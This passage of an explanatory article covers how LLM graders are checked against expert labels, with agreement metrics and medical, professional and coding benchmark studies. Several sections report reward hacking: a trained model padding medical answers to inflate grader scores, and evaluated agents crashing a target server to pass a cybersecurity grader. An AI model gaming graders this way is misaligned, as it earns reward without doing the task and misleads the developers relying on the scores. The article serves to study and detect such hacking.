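# Checking LLM Graders Against Expert Labels, and Detecting Grader Hacking

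## What a grader is, how it is checked, and what it means to hack one

A grader is a program or a language model that reads another model's output and returns a score. In an evaluation, developers combine the scores into a benchmark result. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and many call the grader a judge, a verifier or an autograder.

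Much of what people want from a language model has no answer key. A unit test can check whether a function sorts a list, but no test that simple can check whether a reply about chest pain is accurate, complete and safe. Doctors could judge the replies, but this would be slow and expensive, and a training run produces far more replies than a panel of doctors could read. Developers therefore use a second model, called a grader, in place of the experts. They usually check the grader by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same outputs. Passing this test shows that the grader works on outputs like the ones tested. It doesn't show whether the grader still works after thousands of training steps in which its scores were the reward, which is harder to establish.

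### Kinds of grader

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for software developers, describes a grader as taking an item and a sample and returning a number from 0 to 1. The item is a row of the dataset, which might contain the question and a reference answer. The sample is the output of the model being graded, which may include text, structured data and tool calls. If the grader is a language model, the developer writes a prompt template, the software fills it in from the item and the sample, and the grading model replies with a list of reasoning steps and a number. Any non-numeric reply counts as 0.

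A grading model has only the information that the prompt's author included. The worked example in OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the grader a reference answer and the policy's answer, but not the patient's case that both of them answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a study of mathematics graders, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added the original question to the prompt of their specially trained graders to give them more context.

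An exact-match grader compares the output with a stored answer and returns 1 or 0. It works for answers such as a city's name or "yes" or "no", but it marks correct answers wrong when they are in an unexpected form. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a benchmark whose grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

A code grader checks an answer by running a program. For a programming task, it runs the test suite. For an agent that books flights, it can check the database for the reservation, regardless of what the agent told the customer. For mathematics, it applies hand-written rules about which expressions are equal. Huang and colleagues tested three popular sets of these rules on language models' answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They had GPT-4o label each answer against the reference, and its labels agreed closely with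 human judgments on 1,000 examples. When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of the correct answers, and this share grew as the answering models got stronger. A typical example is an answer of “3 hours” when the reference is “180 minutes”.

Reference-based graders also start from a known answer but give credit for close answers. OpenAI began its worked example with a grader that mostly measured shared text. It gave "gallstone ileus" 0.82 against the reference "gall stone ileus", which differs only by a space. It gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 against the reference "pituitary adenoma", a different diagnosis with many of the same letters. OpenAI then switched to a language model, which can compare answers by meaning.

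A rubric grader works through a list of criteria, which may apply to only one prompt, and decides whether the output meets each one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the list from the question and a reference answer. Each item has a title, a description and a weight, and is classed as essential, important, optional or pitfall. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studies the AI summaries that Google shows above medical search results. It covers 3,474 summaries and 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. Of these criteria, 28,962 describe content that should appear and 12,218 describe content that should not. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request. The smaller grader in *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) returns all its verdicts on an answer in one pass, which saves computation during training. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each dimension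 of a task and telling the judge it can return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

Pairwise graders receive two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They don't need a reference or a rubric. This makes them useful for checking rubric graders, because a grader that compares whole answers without the rubric may pick the answer that the rubric grader scored lower.

Real systems mix these types. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tags each criterion according to how it should be checked. A small library of functions checks criteria about things that code can extract and verify, such as an option letter or a time, and a language model checks the rest. Huang and colleagues ran the mathematical rules first and used a model to check only the answers that the rules rejected.

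### From verdicts to a score

A rubric grader's yes-or-no verdicts have to become one number before a benchmark or a training algorithm can use them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for a property the answer should have and negative for one it should avoid. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The score is then

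$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer's score is the total weight of the wanted properties it has and the unwanted properties it avoids, divided by the total weight of all properties on the list.

Suppose someone asks a model what to do about sudden, crushing chest pain. The model tells them to call an ambulance now and sit down, and adds that some medicines can help while they wait. A made-up rubric for this prompt has three criteria.

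| Criterion | Weight | Expert's verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to call emergency services at once | +5 | met | 5 |
| Advises chewing an aspirin, unless allergic | +3 | not met | 0 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −2 | not met | 2 |

The score is 7 out of 10, or 0.7. If the grader leniently counts “some medicines can help” as advice to chew an aspirin, the middle row earns 3 points and the score becomes 1.0. A training algorithm that receives only the final score cannot distinguish this incomplete reply from a complete one. Under this formula, an empty reply scores 0.2 because it contains no bad advice.

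*Think-with-Rubrics* instead uses one weight for all hard rules and another for all broader principles, and has no negative items. Every weight was positive in the datasets Mahmoud and colleagues trained on, so the second sum in their formula dropped out.

### Comparing the grader with experts

OpenAI recommends that developers build a small evaluation of the grader. The developers write detailed task prompts, collect answers of varying quality from models and human experts, and label each answer with the grade it should get. They then run the grader, whose scores should rank the answers in the same order as the experts do. When the grader gets a case wrong, the developers change its prompt and add the case to the evaluation.

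This check tests little beyond whether the grader puts answers in the right order. A grader that adds 0.2 to every answer's score would pass. That error would not affect a choice between two answers, but it would make a benchmark score inaccurate. The check is also only as good as the grades it uses as a reference. In its worked example, OpenAI wrote that domain experts should confirm the ordering for any production use, but it used its own o3 model in their place, so the example tested agreement between two OpenAI models.

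OpenAI is retiring its Evals platform, the product that the guide documents. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced this on 3 June 2026, existing evaluations will become read-only on 31 October, and the platform will shut down on 30 November. Existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI directs Evals users to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. The checking procedure does not depend on the platform and works with any grader.

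It is natural to check a rubric grader one criterion at a time, so researchers count verdicts instead of comparing orders. In an invented example, experts make 1,000 criterion decisions, marking 770 met and 230 not met.

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 700 | 70 | 770 |
| Experts: not met | 80 | 150 | 230 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of decisions on which the grader and the experts agree, which here is 700 plus 150 out of 1,000, or 85%. The 80 criteria that only the grader credited are false positives, and the 70 that only the experts credited are false negatives.

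A false-positive figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. Those 80 cases are 8% of all decisions but 35% of the 230 criteria that the answers failed to meet. Both conventions are in use. Mahmoud and colleagues compare candidate graders with a panel of stronger models in a table where agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100% in each row, apart from rounding, so the error figures are shares of all decisions. GPT-4o-mini on science prompts has 75.8% agreement, 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives. Its false-positive rate among the unmet criteria alone must be higher than 19.8%, because those criteria are only part of the total.

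Raw agreement has a further weakness, which *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, gives as its reason for using a different measure. When most criteria are met, or most are not, a grader can score well by favouring the common verdict. Macro F1 corrects for this by treating the two verdicts as equally important. The F1 score for one verdict is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the cases in which both sides gave that verdict, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the cases in which only the grader or only the experts gave it. For “met” this is 1,400 / 1,550, or 0.903. For “not met” it is 300 / 450, or 0.667. Macro F1 is the plain average, about 0.785. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, uses the same measure with the physicians' decision as the target. Both benchmarks take it from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations.

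Cohen's kappa deals with the same weakness by asking how much of the agreement chance could have produced. If the grader said “met” 78% of the time at random, and the experts 77% of the time, they would coincide on 0.78 × 0.77 + 0.22 × 0.23 of the decisions, which is 65.1%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.850 - 0.651}{1 - 0.651} \approx 0.57.$$

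Two other invented graders show what the measures detect. One answers “met” every time. The other is strict and makes only 10 false positives but 140 false negatives on the same 1,000 decisions.

| Grader | Agreement | Macro F1 | Kappa | Unmet criteria credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 85% | 0.785 | 0.57 | 35% |
| Always “met” | 77% | 0.435 | 0 | 100% |
| Strict | 85% | 0.820 | 0.65 | 4% |

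An agreement of 77% might look respectable in a results table, but macro F1 and kappa make the empty grader easy to spot. They are much less useful for telling the strict grader from the original one, and that difference matters most for training, because a policy gains reward from false positives and loses it from false negatives. Macro F1 is symmetric, as *LiveMedBench* notes. It is the same whichever set of labels counts as the reference, so on its own it doesn't show whether a grader is too generous or too harsh. These measures also ignore the criteria's weights, so a wrong verdict on the ambulance criterion counts the same as one on the aspirin criterion.

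An analyst who knows both error rates can correct an average benchmark score for the grader's mistakes, provided the rates measured on the labelled set still hold for the outputs under test. Grader hacking is one of the things that can change those rates.

### What counts as hacking

OpenAI uses the term “grader hacking”, or “reward hacking”, when a model in training learns to exploit weaknesses in a model grader. The sign of this is that the model scores highly with the grader but poorly with human experts.

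OpenAI encountered grader hacking in its own worked example, which trained o4-mini to answer questions about medical cases. The model had 100 training cases and was told to respond with exactly one phrase. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, using a prompt that added 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the right disease family and 0.15 for shared words, and subtracted 0.10 for something unrelated. OpenAI adjusted this grader until its scores on the untrained model's answers looked right to o3. During training, scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, with no gain in clinical accuracy. The model had started to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Where the reference answer was aspirin, it might write “chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin…”. None of the grader's five rules took points off for extra material, and the original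 check used answers from before training, when the model had no reason to add any.

OpenAI rewrote the prompt, cut the weight on shared wording to a tenth of the score, and included worked examples of good and bad matches. A model trained with the new grader averaged about 0.72 over three runs on 100 test cases, against 0.67 for the untrained model. Both scores came from the same grader that supplied the training reward, so they can't reveal hacking without expert scores to compare them with, and there are none.

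It helps to keep hacking apart from three ordinary faults that it feeds on. All of them can occur in the chest-pain example.

Random error is variation with no pattern. Anthropic lists non-determinism among the weaknesses of model graders. For example, a grader given the same reply ten times might credit the aspirin criterion in three runs. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this error.

Averaging does not reduce systematic bias. If the grader credits the aspirin criterion whenever a reply mentions any medicine, all ten runs will be wrong on a reply that mentions only other medicines. An expert-labelled set will reveal the bias, but only if it contains enough replies like this.

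A rubric can also be incomplete. Suppose the reply recommends aspirin at a dangerous dose. No criterion mentions dose, so the grader can judge all three criteria correctly and still return 1.0. Experts who mark the same three criteria will agree with it 100% of the time. No measure in the tables above can detect this fault, because the experts answered the same questions as the grader. Detecting it requires someone to judge the answer as a whole. Mahmoud and colleagues build their study on the distinction between grader errors and rubric gaps. They find grader errors by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of a stronger panel on the same criteria, and rubric gaps by comparing strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that do not.

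Any of these faults can persist for years as a modest, stable inaccuracy. Hacking begins when something selects outputs for their scores, whether through training or just by picking the best of several samples. Take the original grader from the 1,000-decision example, which credits 35% of unmet criteria, and suppose its errors are independent from one sample to the next. A developer draws eight replies, none of which meets the aspirin criterion, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the grader has credited at least one of them is $1 - 0.65^8$, or about 97%. An error that affected about a third of the replies now affects nearly every reply that anyone will read, even though the model has not changed.

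*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this effect as a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder to be the one who overestimated most. The paper defines a hacking threshold as the strength of selection beyond which the output becomes more distorted and true quality stops improving. Training differs from selection in that the policy can't learn from a fluke unrelated to a reply's wording, but if the grader favours any mention of medicine, the policy can learn to exploit that bias on every prompt.

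Code graders can also be hacked. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide the cheating it found into solution contamination, where the model obtains the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score well without doing the intended task. On an internal cybersecurity benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success through grader gaming, in which the agent crashed the target server without exploiting the vulnerability the task was about. No training took place during these runs, so the selection presumably happened within the run, where an agent can try different approaches until one passes, or in earlier training on similar tasks.

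Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the reward used in training a proxy for the true reward, and call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. This condition is too strict to be of much use, because if every stochastic policy is allowed, it holds only when one of the two rewards is constant.

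Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the reward. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary human drivers, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a policy trained to maximise speed makes commutes worse.

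This definition is narrower than OpenAI's. The padded medical answers meet OpenAI's definition because they scored higher without being medically better. They would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only if they had become worse than the untrained model's answers. OpenAI's broader definition is more practical for checking graders, because a score that rises while quality stays the same is no longer measuring quality.

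Under the narrower definition, a proxy must agree with the true reward on ordinary outputs. A grader that agrees with experts on the base model's answers therefore meets a precondition for being hacked, and the agreement is no evidence that it will resist hacking. Huang and colleagues found that some graders they had fine-tuned to classify answers more accurately were easier to hack in training than the off-the-shelf models those graders replaced.

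## Studies that compare graders with expert labels

Experts disagree with one another, so a grader's agreement with experts needs to be compared with their agreement with each other. A grader that matches a doctor on 75% of decisions is weak if two doctors match on 95%, and about as good as a doctor if they match on 76%. Most of the studies therefore have at least two people mark the same items. Some compare the grader with each person separately, while others settle the disagreements between people first. Settling them first tends to produce higher agreement figures for the same grader, which makes published results hard to compare.

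### Medical answers

HealthBench includes a set of physician labels for checking its grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these labels. The set contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 items, each of which is one criterion applied to one answer. Most items have verdicts from two physicians, and none has more than five. The set records each physician's verdict separately, including on the 22.5% of items where physicians disagreed. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these labels. Its agreement with physicians and the physicians' agreement with each other both ranged from 55% to 75%.

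That range is wide, so it helps to have one figure for a typical pair of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas give enough detail to estimate it. Physicians marked 77.0% of items as met. Two physicians who did so at random would split on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of the items, and the real physicians split on 22.5%. If every item had exactly two markers, kappa would be 1 − 0.225/0.354, or about 0.36. Kappa converts to macro F1 whenever both sides mark the same share of items as met:

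$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}.$$

This gives the physicians a macro F1 of about 0.68. By this rough estimate, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician slightly better than another physician does.

The labels cover only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. HealthBench also scores answers on criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, and the labels don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies those criteria.

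In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested graders on criteria for individual conversations. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare, with help from eight licensed Japanese physicians, seven of them board-certified specialists. For each conversation, two physicians who had not adapted it marked one answer from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6. A group of the paper's authors, centred on its physicians, settled disagreements. This produced 997 decisions from 77 conversations, and 48% of the decisions were "met".

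The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that were worded the same for both, with a kappa of 0.51 and a macro F1 of 0.756. Hisada and colleagues tested five models as graders in nine configurations, and all nine had a higher macro F1 than this when compared with the settled labels. Scores ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that they ran on their own server with reasoning turned off.

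The best of the nine graders is probably about as good as one of these physicians, and the results don't show that all nine mark better than a physician. The physicians' figure measures their agreement with each other, so it reflects both physicians' errors, whereas the graders' figure measures agreement with the settled labels. If each physician departed from the settled labels on 14% of items, independently of the other, they would agree with each other on about 76% of items (0.86² + 0.14²), although each was right on 86%. The real figures are close to these. Measured against the settled labels, the first physician's verdicts have a macro F1 of 0.858 and the second's 0.898, both above the best grader's. These two scores are inflated because the physicians' own verdicts went into the settled labels.

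The same paper also makes a fairer, though small, comparison on 52 conversations that appear in HealthBench's public label set. These have 852 physician labels on 412 items, but no settled answers. Graders working in English agreed with the physicians less (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.728). The graders look better in the Japanese test, where they reached about 0.85. The criteria, language and labels all differ between the two tests, so the drop to 0.67 can't be attributed to any one of them.

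*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 agreed with experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The study used real questions from the help line of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a US patient organisation. Two oncology fellows, who are doctors training as cancer specialists, independently marked 424 criteria on 40 questions, and GPT-5 marked the same items. GPT-5's average agreement with the two fellows was 0.528 by kappa and 0.838 by F1, compared with 0.518 and 0.855 between the fellows, and these differences are too small to mean much on 424 items.

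The F1 of 0.838 is most likely the F1 for "met" alone, since a kappa of 0.528 corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.76. It is therefore probably a different measure from GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.709 on HealthBench.

Zhao and colleagues also built a separate grader for factual errors, which a rubric may not cover. It splits an answer into individual claims and flags a claim only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, label it incorrect. On 100 hand-checked answers, half from GPT-5 and half from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it had a false-positive rate of 5.8% and a false-negative rate of 3.2%.

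*ClinConsensus* has the largest comparison. Two groups of physicians each labeled the same 11 models' answers to 250 Chinese medical cases, with 30 criteria per case, so each group made 82,500 decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents. The other had 45, all attending physicians or above. *ClinConsensus* compared the graders with each group's labels separately.

| Grader | Macro F1, mostly residents | Macro F1, senior group | Average |
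|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.772, averaged over the 11 models. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below this, and the trained grader scored clearly above it. The developers split the training and test data by which model wrote the answer. Both sets use the same 250 cases, so the trained grader had probably already seen the test criteria applied to other models' answers. Its lead over the untrained version may be smaller on new cases.

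Much of GPT-5.1's disagreement with the physicians comes from strictness. It credited 36.9% of criteria, while the two physician groups credited 51.0% and 54.3%, so its benchmark scores run about 15 points below what physicians would give. Hisada and colleagues found the same tendency in all nine of their configurations, with average scores 0.046 to 0.219 below those from the settled labels. A grader that is too strict on average can still credit particular criteria too easily, and a policy trained against it gains from those false positives.

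### Essays, professional work and code

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, tested graders that give a score on a scale instead of deciding criteria one by one. It compared five grading methods, using five language models, on four expert-graded benchmarks. These covered persuasive essays, two kinds of biology task and the detection of successful attacks on a model's safety training. The study measured the average gap between the grader's and the experts' scores on a common scale. The simplest method, a single rubric, did best and cut this gap by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders.

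RAND's study compared LLM graders with humans in a small pilot using non-experts. The best grader matched and sometimes beat them, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a second expert would be, because non-experts may grade specialist work poorly.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic rubric writing, tested four models as graders on more than 3,400 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The pairs came from ProfBench, where experts had marked answers to professional tasks in fields such as finance, consulting and physics. With the team's own prompt, the models' kappa against the experts ran from 0.556 to 0.581, and GPT-5 mini did best. The team, who had no expertise in the fields, also marked 367 of the criteria and agreed with the experts on 64.0% of them (kappa 0.281). GPT-5 mini did clearly better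 on the same items, agreeing with the experts on 72.5% (kappa 0.455).

The highest agreement comes from software engineering. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests and reorganise code. People marked 200 rubric items on answers from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and three models marked the same items. Kappa with the human marks was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's grader. The gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is at most about four of the 200 verdicts, which is weak grounds for preferring one over the other. The paper describes the markers only as humans and does not report their agreement with each other alongside these results.

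The table below gives Cohen's kappa so that the studies can be compared on a single measure. "≈" marks figures that are estimated or converted from macro F1.

| Material | Labels the grader was compared with | Grader | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench conversations | Individual physicians | ≈0.42 | ≈0.36 |
| Japanese health conversations | Settled by a panel | 0.70 | 0.51 |
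| The overlap with HealthBench | Individual physicians | ≈0.34 | ≈0.46 |
| Pancreatic cancer questions | Individual oncology fellows | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Chinese medical cases (GPT-5.1) | Two physician groups, separately | ≈0.52 | ≈0.54 |
| Professional tasks (367 items) | Experts | 0.46 | 0.28 (non-experts with experts) |
| Coding tasks | Humans | 0.88 | not given |

In the four rows where the grader and a second expert are scored on the same test, their scores differ by at most 0.12, with the grader higher in two and lower in two. This supports the common claim that graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other, though that is a modest claim when the experts' own kappa is around 0.5.

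### Repeating the same mistake

A developer can measure a grader's repeatability without experts by running it several times on the same outputs and counting how often its verdicts change. This test is inexpensive, and graders often do very well on it.

Tkachenko and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. Its average kappa between runs was 0.943, while its kappa with the experts was 0.581. Raghavendra and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 five times on 510 rubric items from 30 answers, and it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. Its average kappa between runs was 0.983, while its kappa with the human markers was 0.88.

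If GPT-5 mini gives the same verdict in every run on about 97% of criteria, a majority vote over eight runs can change only the remaining 3%. Its verdicts differed from the experts' on 27.5% of the 367 re-marked items. Assuming its verdicts on those items are as repeatable as on the rest, voting could remove at most about a tenth of the disagreement, because the rest would recur in every run.

Repeatability is also a poor guide to which grader is more accurate, because a less repeatable grader can match its experts better. Qwen3.8-27B changed more of its verdicts between runs on the Japanese labels than GPT-5 mini did on ProfBench, with any two of its three runs agreeing on 92% to 94% of items. But its kappa with the settled labels was 0.70, higher than GPT-5 mini's with the ProfBench experts. The tasks and labels differ, so this comparison doesn't rank the two models.

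Different graders can also give the same answers very different scores. Tkachenko and colleagues used three graders to score one set of answers against HealthBench's physician-written criteria. The average score was 0.739 from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.675 from GPT-5 mini and 0.571 from Claude Sonnet 5, so they can't all be right about how good the answers are. But all three scored these answers higher than a competing set by a similar margin, so they were useful for comparing the two models.

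High repeatability does not protect against hacking when a grader is only moderately accurate. It may make the grader's remaining errors easier for a policy to learn, because a policy can exploit a consistent bias but not a one-off error.

### What raises agreement

Sometimes a grader marks badly because it can't solve the problem it is marking. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) address this by giving the grader privileged information, such as a correct solution or guidelines written for that problem. This makes grading easier, because a model that couldn't prove a theorem itself may still notice that a proof skips a case the reference solution handles.

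With this help, general-purpose models matched the best results on RewardBench, a test of graders, and beat almost all the models specially tuned for grading. They did better than individual human raters on Vibe-Eval, another benchmark, and came close to expert human graders on Olympiad-level mathematics. Zhou and colleagues also report that weaker models could grade stronger ones this way, which matters when the model under test is the best one available.

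A reference solution helps most when the problem has a definite answer. On open-ended tasks, Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare each answer with an expert's reference and list the flaws it found, then used another call to turn those flaws into new criteria. The criteria reflected particular choices the expert had made, so they could penalize good answers that took a different approach.

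In medicine, a doctor's answer may also be far from complete. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians wrote answers to 285 cases and other physicians marked them. On average, the answers met 10 of the 30 criteria. A grader that treated such an answer as the full solution could penalise a model for correct advice that the doctor had left out. Giving the grader a reference answer also doesn't stop hacking. OpenAI's grader for the medical questions in the previous section had the correct answer in its prompt and still rewarded padded replies.

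Clear criteria probably help too. Before using the coding benchmark, Raghavendra and colleagues had three experts audit every task, and dropped any criterion that at least two called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. They attribute the strong agreement between different graders to criteria that each test one thing and need no outside context. Such criteria may also partly explain why their graders match humans so well, although questions about code may just be easier to settle than questions about medical advice. Nobody tested the same graders on the removed criteria.

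More elaborate grading did not reliably help. In Dev and colleagues' tests, breaking a rubric into smaller criteria and using software to optimise the prompt both did worse than simpler methods. The optimised prompts often fitted synthetic examples too closely. These tests used scores on a scale, so they don't show that yes-or-no rubrics are a mistake. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's macro F1 on the Japanese labels from 0.851 to 0.820 at the low setting and 0.825 at the medium setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score changed by only 0.004.

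Newer or larger models also don't always agree with experts more. GPT-5 mini matched the ProfBench experts slightly better than GPT-5.2 did, and an untrained Qwen3-8B matched the Chinese physicians slightly better than GPT-5.1 did. Because general ability doesn't predict well how graders will rank, it is better to test candidates on labels from the task at hand.

### What agreement leaves untested

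When experts and a grader mark the same criteria, their agreement doesn't measure whether the criteria are right. Hisada and colleagues show this with a question about chest pain. The original HealthBench case came from Brazil, and a plain translation of its rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers. Eighteen models wrote 54 answers in Japanese, and none met this criterion. When the criterion was adapted to Japan, 48 of the answers met it by telling the user to call 119, the correct number there. A grader that followed the translated rubric perfectly would have withheld nine points from each of those 48 answers.

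Some of the original criteria were wrong regardless of country. One deducted eight points from answers that told the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and keep the patient safe, which is good advice. A grader that correctly marked this criterion as met would have lowered a good answer's score.

The larger limitation is that none of these studies marked the outputs of a policy trained against the grader under test. Agreement can vary considerably even among released models. In *ClinConsensus*, the two physician groups had a macro F1 of 0.837 with each other on DeepSeek V3.2's answers and 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's. Different physicians marked different models, which may explain part of the gap. But the low-agreement cases often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. If a policy learned to write more answers like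 these, the grader would have to mark more cases on which even physicians disagree.

The best grader on the Japanese labels was wrong on about 15% of decisions, or roughly two of the 13 criteria for each answer. Its score for an answer was off by 0.144 on average. Some errors raised the score and others lowered it, so they largely cancelled out over the whole set, and the average score was only 0.046 too low. Errors that cancel are tolerable in a benchmark, but training favours answers whose scores the errors raise, so the errors stop cancelling. Measuring this effect requires training a model against the grader and then having experts, or graders not used in the training, mark the new answers.

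## Disagreement among experts and correction for known grader error

To count a grader's errors, a developer needs a correct label for every item, but experts sometimes disagree on the label. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items in HealthBench's public label set. The labels the developer chooses for those items affect the grader's measured error rates, and therefore any score the developer corrects with those rates.

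### Why physicians disagree

To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that predicts each verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met) from an overall average plus an adjustment for the physician and another for the criterion. In this model, the physician accounts for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is residual variance, which neither adjustment explains.

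The physician's share is small because few physicians are consistently lenient or strict. Seven stood out, but removing their votes changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty also made little difference, with no reliable gap in any of 300 pairwise comparisons.

The criterion's share reflects that answers meet some criteria more often than others, which is different from physicians disagreeing about some criteria more than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

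The residual is harder to interpret because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the individual item. They treat all of the residual as noise in physicians' judgment, but it also includes real differences between answers on which physicians agree. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. If two physicians mark every item, the variance within items is half the disagreement rate, or 0.1125. Subtracting the physician component (0.0043) leaves about 0.108, roughly three quarters of the residual variance of 0.148. By this estimate, about 60% of the total variance in the labels comes from physicians judging the same item differently for reasons unrelated to their general leniency.

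Missing information explains a little of this disagreement. In a separate group process, physicians had already tagged the conversations for 8,526 of the items by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of items with no uncertainty and on 28.0% of items where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, so the odds of disagreement (the ratio of splits to agreements) were 2.55 times as high. They disagreed on 13.4% of items where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, an odds ratio of 1.01 compared with items with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

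One plausible reason is that physicians handle missing information differently. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a child but leaves out the child's weight, one physician may assume a typical weight and accept an answer that gives a dose, while another may want the answer to include a question about the weight first. By contrast, when the evidence is unsettled, both can agree that a good answer should mention the uncertainty.

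However, these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and other features did little better. A model using features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording scored 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5. Developers therefore cannot reliably predict which items need another physician.

### Single labels, votes and adjudication

If developers assign physicians at random, averaging many single labels gives a fair estimate of how often physicians would mark a criterion as met. A single label is much less useful for judging a grader's verdict on an individual item, because it doesn't show whether other physicians would have given the same label. Hiring one especially careful physician wouldn't solve this, since general strictness explains little of the disagreement.

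Nearly every disagreement between physicians is a tie that a majority vote can't resolve, because 94.1% of these items have marks from exactly two physicians. Dropping the ties leaves the items that physicians found easier, and a grader's agreement with them on those items may overstate its agreement on the full set.

Extra physicians help most when disagreement comes from occasional slips. If 90% of physicians would mark an item as met, one physician gives that verdict 90% of the time and a majority of three gives it 97%. If only 60% would mark it as met, a majority of three gives that verdict 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%, so another panel could easily reach the opposite result. Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell which case is more common, because no physician marked the same item twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-read atypical breast biopsies repeated their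 own diagnosis only 53% of the time, so slips could account for a sizeable part of the disagreement.

Adjudication means reviewing each disagreement and settling it. Hisada and colleagues did this for the Japanese health conversations. The two physicians, who also reviewed the criteria as they marked, didn't know whether a criterion's wording came from a translation, a model's draft or a specialist. They split on about 222 of the 911 items with identical wording. Settling every split as met would have made the share of met criteria 24 percentage points higher than settling every split as not met.

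Unlike voters, adjudicators can repair an item by supplying a missing fact or rewording an ambiguous criterion. The finding about missing context suggests that these repairs are worth making. Adjudicators should also keep the original votes, because otherwise a label settled by adjudication looks the same as a unanimous one. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend preserving all of the physicians' labels and reporting results separately for agreed and contested items. A grader that disagrees with a unanimous panel is probably wrong, but on a split item its label may just match the minority's.

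### Testing a grader without settled labels

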